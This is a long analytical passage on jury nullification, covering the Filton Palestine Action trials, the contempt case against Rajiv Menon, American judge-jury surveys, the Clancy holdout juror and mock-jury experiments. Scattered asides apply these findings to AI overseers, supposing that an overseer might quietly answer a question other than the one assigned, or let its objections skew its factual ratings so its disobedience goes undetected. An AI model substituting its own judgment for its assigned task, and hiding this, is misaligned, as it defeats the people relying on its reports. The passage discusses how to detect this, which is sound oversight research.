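The same events rarely go before more than one jury, so it is usually hard to tell how much a verdict depended on who the jurors were. A series of English trials over a raid near Bristol allows a comparison. On 6 August 2024, activists from the protest group Palestine Action broke into a factory in Filton run by Elbit Systems, an Israeli weapons company, and damaged property there. Prosecutors charged Charlotte Head and 25 other people, which was too many for one trial, so the courts split them into groups.

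### A question Head had already answered

Head and five others went on trial first, at Woolwich Crown Court in London. She admitted intentionally damaging someone else's property. She argued that she had a lawful excuse because she was trying to destroy weapons that Israel would otherwise use in a genocide in Gaza. Johnson (2026), the trial judge, explains in *Re Rajiv Menon KC*, a later judgment in the same case, that he had already ruled that this was no defence in law.

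On criminal damage, the jurors therefore had to decide whether they were sure that one or more of the defendants had intentionally damaged the property, and whether they were sure that the defendant they were considering had done so personally or had intentionally helped or encouraged someone else to. Head had admitted everything needed to answer yes to both questions. Johnson told the jurors that these questions were unlikely to cause them difficulty.

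He also excluded any evidence that mattered only to the excuse. This covered the history of the Middle East and Head's reasons for believing that Elbit armed Israel and that Israel was committing genocide. He told the jurors to put aside emotion and all views about the war, including their own. Johnson stopped a barrister from asking a security guard whether he knew that Elbit was Israel's largest weapons manufacturer. But the jurors still heard a good deal about the defendants' motives, because several defendants told them what they believed about the company and Gaza.

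On 22 December 2025 Johnson ruled that the lawyers could not use their closing speeches to ask the jurors to apply jury equity or tell them that it existed, which was the usual English rule. He also barred the lawyers from telling the jurors that a judge may not direct a conviction, although that has been settled law since *Wang*. Nobody else in court was to tell them this either, though the two questions they would have to answer pointed towards "guilty".

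The written charge was that the defendants had damaged property "without lawful excuse", but neither question included those words. William Owen's lawyer had used a similar gap between charge and question in 1752, over the word "maliciously". But judges in libel trials kept the question of sedition from every jury, whereas a modern judge withdraws an excuse only if no evidence could support it in law. The JP Morgan jurors, for example, were allowed to decide whether the defendants believed the bank's people would have consented. Still, a juror at Woolwich who read the charge and then the questions might not have found this distinction very convincing.

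While another defendant, Samuel Corner, was giving evidence, a juror asked Johnson in a note whether defendants would have a lawful excuse if they genuinely believed that they were "performing life-saving action" and felt morally compelled to destroy weapons meant for killing civilians. Johnson answered that they would not, and he repeated this in his written directions.

The note is the best evidence of what anyone on that jury was thinking. It shows that a juror cared about the excluded question before any lawyer gave a closing speech, and Johnson's answer makes it less likely that the jurors later misunderstood what he wanted. People who run AI overseers could get similar evidence by letting the overseers ask whether a consideration counts. If an overseer asks, is told no and then fails to answer, the excluded consideration is probably the reason.

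### Menon's closing speech

Rajiv Menon represented Head, who had pleaded not guilty, as she was entitled to, but had admitted everything the jury had to decide. Johnson later acknowledged that this put Menon in a difficult ethical position. Menon addressed the jury on 8 January 2026.

He told the jurors that they could consider what the defendants had said about Gaza and Elbit. He said the judge's early direction to ignore their own views of the war had been fair at the time, but that they had since heard evidence. He read them the charge, pointed out that the words "lawful excuse" were missing from their questions, and explained that the judge had withdrawn that defence. They might think this amounted to an order to convict, he said, but the judge was "absolutely forbidden" to give one.

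Menon then told them about Penn and Mead and read out the Old Bailey plaque. He gave the heroic version of the story, in which the jurors refused to convict and went two days without food or water, and left out their partial verdict. He said the Woolwich jurors should acquit, that doing so would take "great courage and independence", and that nobody could fine or imprison them for it. He also insisted he was not asking them to disregard the judge's directions.

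Johnson ruled four days later that the speech had breached his orders. Menon objected that he had never used the phrase "jury equity" or told the jurors that they could acquit according to conscience. Johnson replied that the plaque describes a right of juries to give verdicts "according to their convictions", and that this is the same thing. He left open whether a barrister may mention the plaque just to impress on jurors how important their task is. He also counted six places where Menon had told the jury that a judge may not direct a conviction. He found that Menon had misdescribed the answer to the juror's note and wrongly suggested that the court was protecting Elbit.

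Much of what Menon said about the law was true, and he never explicitly told the jurors to ignore it. But he put the withdrawn defence, the limits on the judge, Penn's jury and the request for an acquittal in an order that made his meaning hard to miss. Johnson was right that this informed the jury of its power, though that doesn't settle whether a court should forbid a barrister to do so.

Before the jurors decided, Johnson gave them further directions and told them to disregard some of Menon's speech.

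### The verdicts

| Trial ended | Defendants | Aggravated burglary | Criminal damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Head and five others | All six acquitted | No agreement |
| May 2026 | The same six | Not retried | Four convicted, two acquitted |
| August 2026 | Eight others | Not charged | One convicted, no agreement on seven |

The burglary acquittals in February are poor evidence of nullification. Aggravated burglary requires a weapon, and an ordinary tool counts as one only if the burglar intends to injure or incapacitate somebody with it. A defendant can admit smashing equipment and still deny that intent. Jurors who had a reasonable doubt about it would have been following their instructions when they acquitted.

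Bean, Dingemans and Stuart-Smith (2026), in *In the matter of contempt proceedings against Rajiv Menon KC*, record that prosecutors then sought to retry all six on every count the jury had left undecided. The retrial was due to begin on 7 April. Childs (2026), in *UN Experts Blast ‘Exceptional and Harsh’ Treatment of Palestine Action Lawyer*, reports that Head and other defendants chose to represent themselves towards the end of the retrial. Head told the court that her barristers were kind, smart and wise, but that after some of its decisions she no longer felt they were "permitted to represent me" properly.

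The jury convicted Head and three others in May, and in June the judge sentenced her to six years in prison. He found that the crime had a "terrorist connection", because the raid aimed to shut Elbit down and end what the defendants saw as British complicity in war crimes. Motive can affect a sentence without affecting guilt, so the judge could consistently hold against Head a motive that could not help her before the jury. The jurors who answered the two narrow questions had no say in that, much as Shipley's jurors had no say in how the judge treated their verdict of "guilty of publishing only".

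The August trial took place at the Old Bailey before a different judge, Patrick Field. In *Jury fails to reach verdict in Palestine Action trial!*, Oatley (2026) says the defendants were accused of organising the raid. They were charged with criminal damage and violent disorder. The judge stopped the violent disorder charge against one of them, William Plastow, because the prosecution had not produced enough evidence. The jurors deliberated for more than 37 hours.

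Novara Media's *Jury Refuses to Convict Palestine Action Activists* (2026) describes the result as a refusal. This is misleading, because a jury that cannot agree has decided nothing about the defendants. English judges can accept a majority verdict of ten to two after long deliberations. If Field allowed this, the deadlock means that neither side could get ten votes, and as many as nine jurors may have wanted to convict.

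A fourth jury was trying six more defendants at Woolwich in the autumn. Skwawkbox's *judge sends jury home in 3rd Filton trial* (2026), a post on a left-wing blog that strongly supports the defendants, reports that the judge had discharged the whole jury by 4 November for undisclosed reasons and that prosecutors planned a retrial. The post links this to juries that refused to convict, but judges also discharge juries over illness, misconduct or problems with the evidence. The post also says that these defendants were free to explain why they had acted against Elbit. The retrial may still produce a verdict to compare with those in Head's trials. Courts also planned a further trial for February or March 2027.

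### Whether the February jurors nullified

The February jury did not reach a verdict on Head's charge of criminal damage. She had admitted the facts, and the law as the judge stated it left her no defence, so an acquittal would have been perverse even by the Court of Appeal's strict test. It is hard to see what honest doubt about the evidence could have kept jurors from agreeing to convict.

Other explanations are possible. One defendant, Jordan Devlin, had not given evidence, so jurors might have been unsure what he had done. That could explain a deadlock about Devlin but not one about Head. Jurors might also have been confused, because the charge mentioned lawful excuse but the questions did not, and because a barrister and a judge had given them different accounts of what they could consider. Or they might have thought that Johnson had the law wrong and that they were entitled to judge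 the excuse. Jurors who acted on that belief would still have been refusing to apply the law as instructed, but they would have thought they were applying the real law, as some of Penn's jurors probably did.

Most likely, several jurors understood the two questions and would not convict. The evidence for this is stronger than in most of the historical cases, because the questions were written down, the defendant had admitted the answers, and a juror had asked about the excuse that the judge excluded. This is still an inference, and the evidence doesn't show how many jurors refused.

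It is much less clear whether Menon's speech made the difference. Johnson wrote that it is "impossible to know for certain" whether the breaches, or the extra directions that followed, contributed to the deadlock. The juror's note suggests that at least one juror may already have been sympathetic before the speech. Such a juror could still have learned from it that holding out was allowed, which the two jurors in Krieger's case in Canada evidently did not know.

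Comparing February with May does not settle the matter, because several things changed at once. The defendants and the raid were the same, and the May jury convicted Head without hearing Menon's speech. But the burglary charge had also gone, the defendants had taken over from their barristers, and the jurors were different.

The change of jurors could explain the different result on its own. Suppose one person in five would refuse to convict Head whatever anyone said in court, and jurors never change each other's minds. About 44% of juries would contain at least three such people, enough to prevent even a ten-to-two majority conviction. If two juries tried her, there would be about a 50% chance that only one could convict. Real jurors do influence each other, and the one-in-five figure is invented, but the example shows how little can be learned from two juries about the effect of a speech.

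The May verdicts are more useful as evidence about the May jury, which convicted four of the six defendants and acquitted two, although all six were on trial over the same protest. Jurors would have had an obvious reason to treat the defendants differently if they were asking what each person had done or helped others to do, but little reason if they were voting on whether the raid was justified. They may have found some defendants more sympathetic than others, so the split doesn't prove that they kept to the assigned question.

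The August deadlock is weaker evidence of nullification than February's. Jurors can honestly disagree about whether someone accused of organising a raid knew what would happen or did enough to help. The jury also convicted one defendant, so not every juror was refusing to punish anyone for the damage. Some may have objected on grounds of conscience to convicting the other seven, but the reports contain no admission like Head's that would help rule out ordinary doubt.

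### The contempt case against Menon

The courts could not punish the February jurors for failing to agree, but they could act against Menon, the barrister who had addressed them. The prosecution raised the possibility of contempt straight after the speech. Johnson postponed the matter to avoid disrupting the trial, and in February he sent the papers to the High Court, where a judge began contempt proceedings.

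Menon appealed and won on 12 May, when Bean and colleagues held that the High Court had no power to start such a case on its own initiative if the alleged contempt had taken place in the Crown Court. They returned the matter to Johnson, who could drop it or refer it to another High Court judge sitting in the Crown Court, to the Attorney General or to the barristers' regulator.

On 22 June Johnson decided that Menon had a case to answer, which was not a finding of contempt. He started from the view that a barrister with a clean record over 33 years was very unlikely to disobey a judge deliberately. But Menon had known about the rulings, had apparently scripted the speech, and had not explained how he could have thought it complied with them. Menon's lawyers said that he had consulted other barristers about what he could say and had been astonished by the accusation. They argued that contempt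 requires an intention to interfere with justice. Johnson thought the law probably required less, and that there was enough evidence for another judge to consider even if they were right.

Johnson took seriously the argument that prosecuting a barrister over a speech would make others afraid to defend their clients, but he weighed it against the need to enforce his rulings in the remaining Filton trials and to be fair to lawyers who had obeyed them. If Menon could ignore the ban without consequences, a barrister who complied would put their own client at a disadvantage. This is a good reason to enforce a rule consistently, though it does not show that the rule is a good one.

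Another judge, Nicklin, reviewed the papers afresh and started contempt proceedings on 29 June. He wrote in *In the matter of contempt proceedings against Rajiv Menon KC* (Crown Court at Woolwich, 2026) that people taking part in a trial cannot choose which rulings to obey, because the law provides other ways to correct a wrong one. But an appeal is little use to the defence at that point in a trial, since the jury will usually reach a verdict before a higher court can decide whether the speech should have been allowed.

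The hearing was due on 28 July. Four days earlier, Males (2026), in *Rajiv Menon KC, Re*, put it on hold so that the Court of Appeal could first consider whether the Crown Court still had the power to conduct it. Menon argues that a judge must use this power almost immediately or not at all. Johnson had rejected that argument because acting during the trial would have been unfair to Head, and because judges in older cases had warned against punishing contempt in haste. Males decided only that Menon's challenge might be arguable.

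The case was still unresolved in early December. Menon could be imprisoned for up to two years. Jewish Voice for Liberation's *UN on the "Chilling" treatment of Rajiv Menon KC* (2026), a campaign group's article in his support, lists 15 and 16 December as his trial dates but does not cover what happened to the challenge to the court's power. Three United Nations human rights experts have written to the British government with concerns about the proceedings. His chambers believe that nobody in Britain has previously been prosecuted for contempt over what they said in a closing speech.

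According to Childs, Menon said in late November that barristers at a recent Palestine Action trial had "held back a bit" because they were worried about where they could end up. Menon has an obvious interest in saying so, but the case probably did have some effect on them. If he is right, the later Filton juries are hearing more cautious speeches than the February jury did, which will make their verdicts even harder to compare.

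## What judges and jurors report about how often it happens

In England it is a crime to ask jurors what they said in the jury room, so researchers cannot find out from the Filton jurors why they failed to agree about Charlotte Head. The United States is more permissive, and researchers there have sent questionnaires to thousands of jurors after their trials and asked judges to write down the verdict they would have given.

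Researchers need these methods because they can't tell from an acquittal rate whether the acquittals come from nullification or from weak cases. The judge's private verdict lets them compare the jury's answer with that of someone who heard the same witnesses. The judge can be wrong and, as Vaughan saw, honest people can disagree about the same testimony, but the comparison still narrows the search to the trials in which judge and jury disagreed.

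### Kalven and Zeisel's questionnaire

Harry Kalven, a law professor, and Hans Zeisel, a social scientist, were the first to survey judges about jury verdicts on a large scale. For *The American Jury* (1966), they asked trial judges what the jury had decided, what they would have decided without a jury and, if the two differed, why they thought the jury had disagreed with them. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), a partial replication by Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, reports that the original sample covered 3,576 criminal trials held in 1954, 1955 and 1958 before 555 judges in 47 states and Washington, D.C.

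Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the trials, if half of the hung juries count as convictions and half as acquittals. The jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted in 19% of trials, and convicted someone the judge would have acquitted in only 3%.

Kalven and Zeisel then used the judges' comments to explain the disagreements. When a judge gave several reasons, they divided the credit among those reasons. By this count, the evidence accounted for 54% of the disagreement, jurors' feelings about the law for 29%, and their feelings about the defendant for 11%. The rest came from differences in the lawyers' skill and from facts that only the judge knew.

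The 29% is the study's closest figure for nullification, but it covers a wide range of attitudes. Some jurors disliked the law itself, such as the rules on gambling or hunting. Others accepted the law but thought that the victim was partly to blame, that the harm was trivial or that the likely sentence was too severe. Mary Rice's jurors, who did not want her hanged for stealing a watch, would also have belonged in this category.

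It also depends on what judges believed about jury discussions they had not heard. A judge who considers the evidence overwhelming will tend to look for another explanation of an acquittal, and the jurors' dislike of the law is an easy one. Kalven and Zeisel acknowledged that they could not be sure whether the judges understood the jurors or were stereotyping them.

### How doubt frees jurors to follow their values

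Kalven and Zeisel thought that jurors' values mattered mostly when the evidence was close. They did not think that jurors often refused to convict in a clear case when they knew the law required it. In *Liberation Reconsidered*, Farrell and Givelber (2010) summarise their argument that a close case "liberates" jurors from the law's demands and lets them express other values in their verdict.

Suppose a man is on trial for injuring a neighbour who had bullied him for years. If a camera filmed him attacking the neighbour from behind, a sympathetic juror will probably still convict. But if the only witnesses disagree about who struck first, the same juror has a legitimate reason to acquit, and her sympathy makes that reason seem stronger. She can then acquit without deciding to ignore the law. Kalven and Zeisel thought jurors were seldom aware of sympathy affecting them this way, and they adopted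 the phrase of a judge in their study, who said that a jury in this position may "hunt for doubt".

If they were right, most of the influence of jurors' values is a mixture of deliberate and unintended substitution, and the juror herself could not say how much of each was involved. This makes nullification harder to count, and values could affect a great many verdicts even if there were few outright refusals.

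### The same comparison fifty years later

Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with trials from 2000 and 2001. The National Center for State Courts had collected the data to study hung juries in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. Judges recorded their own verdict before they heard the jury's. Unlike Kalven and Zeisel, the researchers also had questionnaires from the jurors, so they did not have to rely on judges to learn how jurors saw the evidence.

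| Outcome | 1950s | 2000–01 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would convict, jury convicted | 62.0% | 58.5% |
| Judge would acquit, jury acquitted | 13.4% | 11.6% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquitted | 16.9% | 16.0% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicted | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| Jury hung | 5.5% | 8.8% |

With hung juries divided as before, the rate of agreement was 75%, not reliably different from the earlier 78%. Juries were still much more likely to be lenient than harsh, although cases where they were harsher than the judge had become more common. The similarity is striking because juries had since become more representative of the population and defendants had gained better access to lawyers. But the newer sample has only 318 trials, and the researchers chose two of the four places because they were known for hung juries.

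Eisenberg and colleagues conclude from the questionnaires that juries require more proof than judges do, which could explain why juries acquit more often without any appeal to conscience. Judges and jurors each rated the strength of the evidence from 1 to 7, with 7 the strongest for conviction. Among cases that judges rated 4, judges would have convicted about 65% of the time and juries convicted about half the time. Among cases that judges rated 5, the figures were more than 90% for judges and nearly 80% for juries. A jury that acquits because it requires more proof is following its instruction about reasonable doubt, and may be following it better than the judge would have.

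The data also fit Kalven and Zeisel's argument that values matter most in close cases. Judges had rated the evidence in 50 trials where the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted. They placed 35 of these in the middle of the scale, from 3 to 5, and the other 15 at 6 or 7. Jurors who wanted more proof would produce this pattern, but so would jurors who used ordinary doubts as cover for sympathy. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without knowing what jurors thought of the law.

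The jurors' own ratings are more informative about outright defiance. Of 48 acquittals in which the judge would have convicted and the jurors had rated the evidence, only two came from juries that considered the prosecution's case strong, with an average rating of 6 or 7. If the jurors reported their views accurately, very little of the leniency that Kalven and Zeisel found came from juries freeing people they thought were obviously guilty.

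However, jurors filled in their questionnaires after the verdict. Someone who has just acquitted a defendant out of sympathy has a reason to remember the evidence as thin. Researchers could have tested this by asking jurors to rate the evidence before deliberations began, but in a real trial that might have influenced them. People who run AI overseers could easily ask each one to rate the evidence before telling it what decision depends on the rating.

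The four places also differed widely. Leaving out hung juries, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted in 25 of 76 trials in Washington, or 33%, but in only 3 of 79 in Phoenix, or 4%. Phoenix juries were harsher than the judge slightly more often than they were more lenient. Judge and jury agreed in only a third of Washington's weapons cases, though there were only 12 of them. These gaps can't be attributed to the jurors alone, because prosecutors in each city decide which cases to settle and which to take to trial. But they suggest that even an accurate national rate would be a poor guide to any particular courthouse.

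### Asking jurors without asking them

*Nullification at Work* (Hannaford-Agor and Hans, 2003), which used the same data to look for nullification, explains why the researchers decided not to ask jurors directly whether they had nullified. A juror who admitted disregarding the law might have given one side grounds for an appeal. Jurors who had nullified might also have lied, and many would not have known which considerations had decided their vote.

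The researchers therefore approached the subject indirectly. They asked jurors in 372 felony trials to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how fair the law was, how fair the legally correct outcome would be, how harsh the consequences of a conviction were likely to be and how much they had worried about those consequences.

Most jurors thought the law was fair. The average fairness rating was 5.7 overall, 6.0 on juries that convicted on most charges, 5.3 on juries that mostly acquitted and 5.2 on juries that hung. Even the least satisfied groups, such as juries that acquitted in sexual assault cases, gave average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. Lower ratings were still associated with acquittals after Hannaford-Agor and Hans controlled for the strength of the evidence and the credibility of the police and the defendant.

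By contrast, juries that convicted reported worrying slightly more about what would happen to the defendant than juries that acquitted. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Old Bailey records, where juries became more willing to convict once the defendant no longer faced hanging, because prison is a much milder threat. The timing of the questionnaire could also explain the result, since jurors who had acquitted someone no longer had a punishment to worry about.

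A low fairness rating alone does not show that a juror nullified. A juror can think a law unfair and apply it anyway, and a juror who acquitted for lack of proof may also feel that the prosecution itself was unfair. Hannaford-Agor and Hans therefore looked for trials that combined strong evidence for the prosecution, a failure to convict and low fairness ratings.

Juries rated the evidence as extremely strong in 53 trials and convicted on most charges in 46 of them. Only four of the 53 ended mainly in acquittals. In two of those four, the jurors thought the law and the correct outcome were about as fair as other jurors did, or fairer, which left two possible cases of nullification.

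One of the two was a drugs trial in which the jurors thought the police evidence important but not very believable, and worried about a harsh sentence. They acquitted the defendant of two charges but convicted him of a third, and he still went to prison for between five and ten years. The other was a sexual assault trial in which the jury acquitted on five of six charges. The judge thought the evidence favoured the defence, so the acquittals may have been correct.

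The list is longer if the judges' view of the evidence is used instead. Judges thought the prosecution had a strong case in 126 trials, and in 30 of these the jury mostly acquitted or hung. Jurors gave low fairness ratings in seven of the 30, including four drug cases. But in all seven, the jurors found the evidence more ambiguous than the judge did, and in several they seem to have distrusted the police. Jurors who disbelieve a police officer are still doing the job the court gave them, even if the judge believes the officer.

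Concerns about fairness played some part in 12 of the 46 trials in which the jury hung on at least one charge, and appeared to be the only cause in three of those 12. The other nine usually also involved ambiguous evidence or jurors who could not get along.

After controlling for the evidence, the type of charge and the city, Eisenberg and colleagues found no reliable sign that juries with more Black members were less likely to convict, although commentators have often attributed nullification in American cities to Black jurors who do not want to send more Black men to prison. Juries with more Black members did rate the law as somewhat less fair, but trust in the police and the courts also predicted those ratings. In Washington, where the press had blamed hung juries on Black women, the only reliable predictor of a deadlock was how the jurors dealt with one another during deliberations.

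Hannaford-Agor and Hans think, much as Kalven and Zeisel did, that jurors' sense of fairness mostly works by changing how they see the evidence. This limits what the search for nullification could find, because if jurors who dislike a law come to see the evidence as weaker, the trial is left out of the strong-evidence group before anyone looks at their fairness ratings. The same problem would arise with an AI overseer whose objection to a question had already influenced its estimate of the facts. Its ratings would be consistent with its answer, so they would show no sign of disobedience.

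Film crews have occasionally recorded real deliberations with the court's permission. In 1986 American public television filmed a Wisconsin jury whose members openly discussed acquitting the defendant because they disagreed with applying the law to him, and then acquitted him. In 1997 CBS filmed four trials in Arizona. In one, a juror who favoured acquittal gave the unfairness of the law as one of his reasons, the jury hung, and a second jury convicted. Nullification, or something very like it, therefore appeared in two of the five trials. We cannot estimate a rate from five trials chosen for television, and jurors may behave differently when they know they are being filmed. But the recordings do show that jurors sometimes give reasons in deliberation that a questionnaire would probably have missed.

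### A low estimate and a high one

Any estimate depends on what counts. The table applies four definitions to the American figures.

| What counts as nullification | Calculation | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| The jury thought the evidence extremely strong, mostly acquitted and had doubts about fairness | 2 of 372 | 0.5% |
| The judge thought the evidence strong, the jury mostly acquitted or hung, and jurors had doubts about fairness | 7 of 372 | 1.9% |
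| The share of disagreement that Kalven and Zeisel attributed to jurors' feelings about the law | 29% of 22% | about 6% |
| The judge would have convicted and the jury acquitted or hung | 16.0% + 6.9% | about 23% |

The low estimate, 0.5%, comes closest to nullification in the strict sense of a deliberate refusal. It is probably too low, because it leaves out hung juries and anyone who adjusted their view of the evidence to fit the verdict they wanted. It also relies on each jury's average ratings, which can hide one or two determined nullifiers. Adding the three hung juries with no apparent cause except fairness brings the total to at most five trials, or 1.3%.

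The high estimate, 23%, rests on the assumption that the judge is always right and every jury more lenient than the judge is disobedient. It is not a credible measure of deliberate refusal, but it makes more sense as a ceiling under the wider definition in *Jury Nullification* (Horowitz, Kerr and Niedermeier, 2001), which includes jurors whose biases change their verdict without their noticing. Horowitz, Kerr and Niedermeier argue that the result of the trial is the same whether jurors are unwilling or unable to follow the law. Their definition would also cover biased convictions, and adding every conviction of a defendant the judge would have acquitted raises the ceiling to 28%. The true rate could be higher still, because judge and jury may share a bias and agree on the wrong verdict.

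Jurors seem most likely to nullify deliberately in somewhere between 1% and 6% of American criminal trials. The upper end may apply better to the 1950s, since Kalven and Zeisel included minor offences that many jurors did not take seriously, while the later study covered only felonies. The whole range is well below the 26% of federal liquor trials that ended in acquittal at the height of Prohibition. Since most American defendants plead guilty without a trial, deliberate nullification affects a smaller share of all criminal cases than of trials.

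English researchers reached a similar figure with a different method. For *The Jury at Work* (1972), Sarah McCabe and Robert Purves of Oxford University examined 173 acquittals and concluded that 15, about 9%, went against the evidence. They attributed the rest to causes such as a weak prosecution case, witnesses who let the prosecution down or a believable explanation from the defendant. At that rate, acquittals against the evidence would have made up about 2.5% of all trials in the American sample of 2000 and 2001.

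In that same American sample, the judge would have convicted in 58% of the trials that ended in acquittal. This figure is far higher than 9% mostly because the researchers asked different questions. A judge who would have convicted can still accept that a reasonable jury might not, whereas McCabe and Purves were looking for acquittals that the evidence could not explain. Someone who compares an AI overseer's answers with those of a second overseer should expect the same problem, because the two could disagree many times more often than the first one disobeys.

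### The holdout in the Clancy trial

In September 2026 a murder trial in Plymouth, Massachusetts, gave the public an unusually full account of a deadlocked jury. Lindsay Clancy, a former labour and delivery nurse, had strangled her three young children with exercise bands in 2023 and never disputed it. Her lawyer said she had lost control of her mind because of postpartum psychosis, a rare illness that can follow childbirth. Prosecutors said she knew what she was doing and had sent her husband out on errands to be alone with the children. The jurors had to decide whether the prosecution had proved beyond reasonable doubt that she was criminally responsible.

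Eleven jurors wanted to find Clancy not guilty by reason of insanity, and one man did not. According to PBS, the foreperson told Judge William Sullivan that a single juror was refusing to follow the law on reasonable doubt. Her lawyer asked Sullivan to dismiss the juror. Sullivan said he could not side with "one juror or 11", read the instruction on reasonable doubt again and sent the jury back to deliberate. The next day the lawyer asked the state's highest court to have the juror removed or at least questioned (WYSU, 2026), but the trial ended in a mistrial that day, after more than 38 hours of deliberation.

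Four days later, the foreperson said in a television interview that the man had admitted having reasonable doubt, and that she was so excited she began signing the verdict forms. According to CTV News, she remembered him then adding that he was "still not going to say" Clancy was not guilty by reason of insanity. If she remembered correctly, he deliberately refused to apply the law, because he knew he had a reasonable doubt and had heard the judge explain what verdict that required. Unlike most of the refusals on record, this one went against the defendant.

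Other jurors supported parts of her account. One told the same interviewer that the holdout "had the hardest time getting off the fact" that Clancy had killed her children (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That sounds more like unintended substitution, in which a juror is asked whether the defendant was responsible for something terrible but answers whether she did it. Another juror, Nick Dargie, told ABC News that he had asked the holdout several times for evidence to support his view, and that the man could not give any (Kindelan and Lantz, 2026).

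On 17 September, after a fierce public backlash, the holdout himself said that he had never doubted that Clancy knew what she was doing (Brown and Stambaugh, 2026, in *Reports*). He also said that he was certain of her guilt and that the other jurors would not listen to him (Casey, in *Holdout juror in Clancy trial didn't have 'any doubts'*). If so, he did what the judge had told him to do. By mid-October he had defended his decision in several more interviews (Gunn, 2026, in *Lindsay Clancy holdout juror reveals what convinced him of her guilt*).

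The two accounts may be less contradictory than they look. The man might have conceded during a long argument that some of the medical evidence troubled him, and the foreperson, who badly wanted a verdict, might have heard "reasonable doubt". He might also have used those words without understanding that they required a vote of not guilty. Or he might have said exactly what she remembers and later, when criticized, persuaded himself or pretended that he had been certain all along. We can't tell from the public interviews which of these happened.

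The eleven were not neutral witnesses either, since they had spent days trying and failing to change this man's mind. The Second Circuit warned in *Thomas* that a large majority can come to believe that anyone who disagrees must be ignoring the law. The eleven may not have kept to the assigned question themselves. The foreperson said that Clancy plainly loved her children, "so she had to have snapped". This can be a reasonable inference about her state of mind, but sympathy for a loving and desperately ill mother would lead to the same conclusion. Reporters had little reason to ask the eleven whether they had followed their instructions, because they had taken the popular side.

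The court proceedings had already revealed that one juror was holding out and that the foreperson accused him of ignoring the law on reasonable doubt. The interviews added what other jurors remembered him saying in the jury room, and his own denial that he had any doubts. But the jurors gave their accounts after they knew how the trial had ended, and the holdout gave his after strangers had condemned him for it. A short written statement from each juror before the final vote, giving their view of Clancy's responsibility and how sure they were, would have been better evidence than any of the interviews. Courts do not collect such statements, because jurors' reasons are private, but the designers of an amplification system could require them from every overseer.

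## Mock-jury experiments on instructions and conscience

The Filton trials differed from each other in several ways, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing an invented trial to many mock juries, groups of research participants who decide the case. If they assign participants at random and change only one paragraph of the judge's instructions, a difference in verdicts too large to be chance must come from that paragraph.

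Mock-jury researchers write the evidence, so they can also make the defendant plainly guilty, for example by including a confession and an eyewitness. An acquittal is then difficult to explain as honest doubt. In the American surveys, disagreements about the strength of the evidence made nullification hard to count.

Several of these experiments test the opposite predictions that Leventhal and Bazelon made in *Dougherty* about the effects of telling jurors of their power. Leventhal also assumed that most jurors already know about it, which looks doubtful. Horowitz and colleagues cite a New York City survey in which no more than 5% of eligible jurors knew that juries could nullify. In a 1998 National Law Journal poll, three-quarters of respondents said they would do what they thought right whatever the judge told them. That figure probably exaggerates jurors' defiance, since saying this to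 a pollster has no consequences and many people think following the law is right. But the surveys suggest that some jurors would be willing to follow their consciences and don't know that the law protects them if they do.

### Horowitz's experiments of 1985 and 1988

In an experiment published in 1985, the psychologist Irwin Horowitz played recordings of trials to 45 six-person juries. Each jury heard one of three cases, in which a robber had killed a grocery store owner, a drunk driver had killed a pedestrian on a foggy motorway exit at one in the morning, or a nurse had killed a terminally ill cancer patient to end the patient's suffering. The evidence of guilt was strong in all three.

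The instructions also varied. Some juries heard Ohio's standard instructions, which did not mention nullification. Others heard Maryland's, under which the judge's account of the law was "not binding upon you". The rest heard a much stronger version, based on a proposal by the legal scholar Jon Van Dyke. It told jurors that they had final authority to decide whether to apply the law to the defendant, and that they should bring the community's feelings and their own consciences into the discussion. It added that nothing would bar them from acquitting if the law would produce an unjust result.

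Juries that heard the strong instruction were more likely to acquit the nurse and more likely to convict the drunk driver. The instruction made no difference in the robbery case. Maryland's wording did not change the verdicts in any of the cases.

The strong instruction also led jurors to spend less time discussing the evidence and more time discussing the instruction and their own experiences. In the nurse's case, they also spent longer discussing the defendant's character, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

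The drunk driver's case counts against Bazelon's view that an instruction mentioning only acquittal would not help jurors convict out of prejudice. Diamond, in *When Ethics and Empirics are Entwined*, suggests that the instruction made jurors feel less bound by the law in general, so those disgusted by the driver felt free to act on that feeling. The law made it rather hard to convict him of vehicular homicide, the most serious charge, so some of these juries may have convicted him of more than the prosecution had proved. The case is an imperfect test of Bazelon's claim, though, because in Van Dyke's wording, jurors had final authority over whether to apply the law as well as the freedom to acquit. A juror could take that authority as permission to be harsh.

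Horowitz tested nine combinations of case and instruction, with about five juries for each. With so few juries, finding no difference in the robbery case is weak evidence that a nullification instruction would not affect ordinary trials. Diamond adds that jurors might respond differently if the evidence were weaker. The same reservation applies to Maryland's instruction, because a case with overwhelming evidence would not reveal the danger the instruction posed to defendants in real trials.

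Horowitz's larger follow-up in 1988 used 144 six-person juries. He kept the drunk driver and the nurse and replaced the robbery with a case of illegal gun possession, based on the Wisconsin trial that American public television had filmed. This time the defence lawyer asked some juries to nullify, and the prosecutor sometimes answered by reminding them of their duty to follow the law.

| Case | Strong instruction, 1985 | Message from judge or defence lawyer, 1988 |
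|---|---|---|
| Robbery and murder | No difference | Not used |
| Nurse's mercy killing | More lenient | More lenient |
| Drunk driver | Harsher | Harsher |
| Illegal gun possession | Not used | More lenient |

The lawyer's plea had a smaller effect than the judge's instruction. When the prosecutor challenged the message, juries became less lenient towards the sympathetic defendants and less harsh towards the driver. Horowitz found that in the trials where a plea for nullification succeeded, juries had judged the worth of the evidence partly by the defendant's intentions and by how the case would turn out. So an overseer allowed to follow its conscience may also assess the facts differently. Its factual answers may need checking even if it uses that permission only in its final decision.

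Diamond concludes from the driver's case that a nullification instruction in every trial would hurt some defendants. If defence lawyers could argue for nullification instead, they could choose not to when the jury was likely to dislike their client. The judge in the Wisconsin trial of Leroy Reed let Reed's lawyer argue for nullification. Reed had an intellectual disability and had broken the terms of his parole by owning a gun. The last juror to agree to acquit him did so with great difficulty, and Diamond thinks an instruction from the judge would have made it easier. Diamond sees this difficulty as a point in favour of the existing arrangement, much as Leventhal would have, because it made the jury take both the law and the case for mercy seriously.

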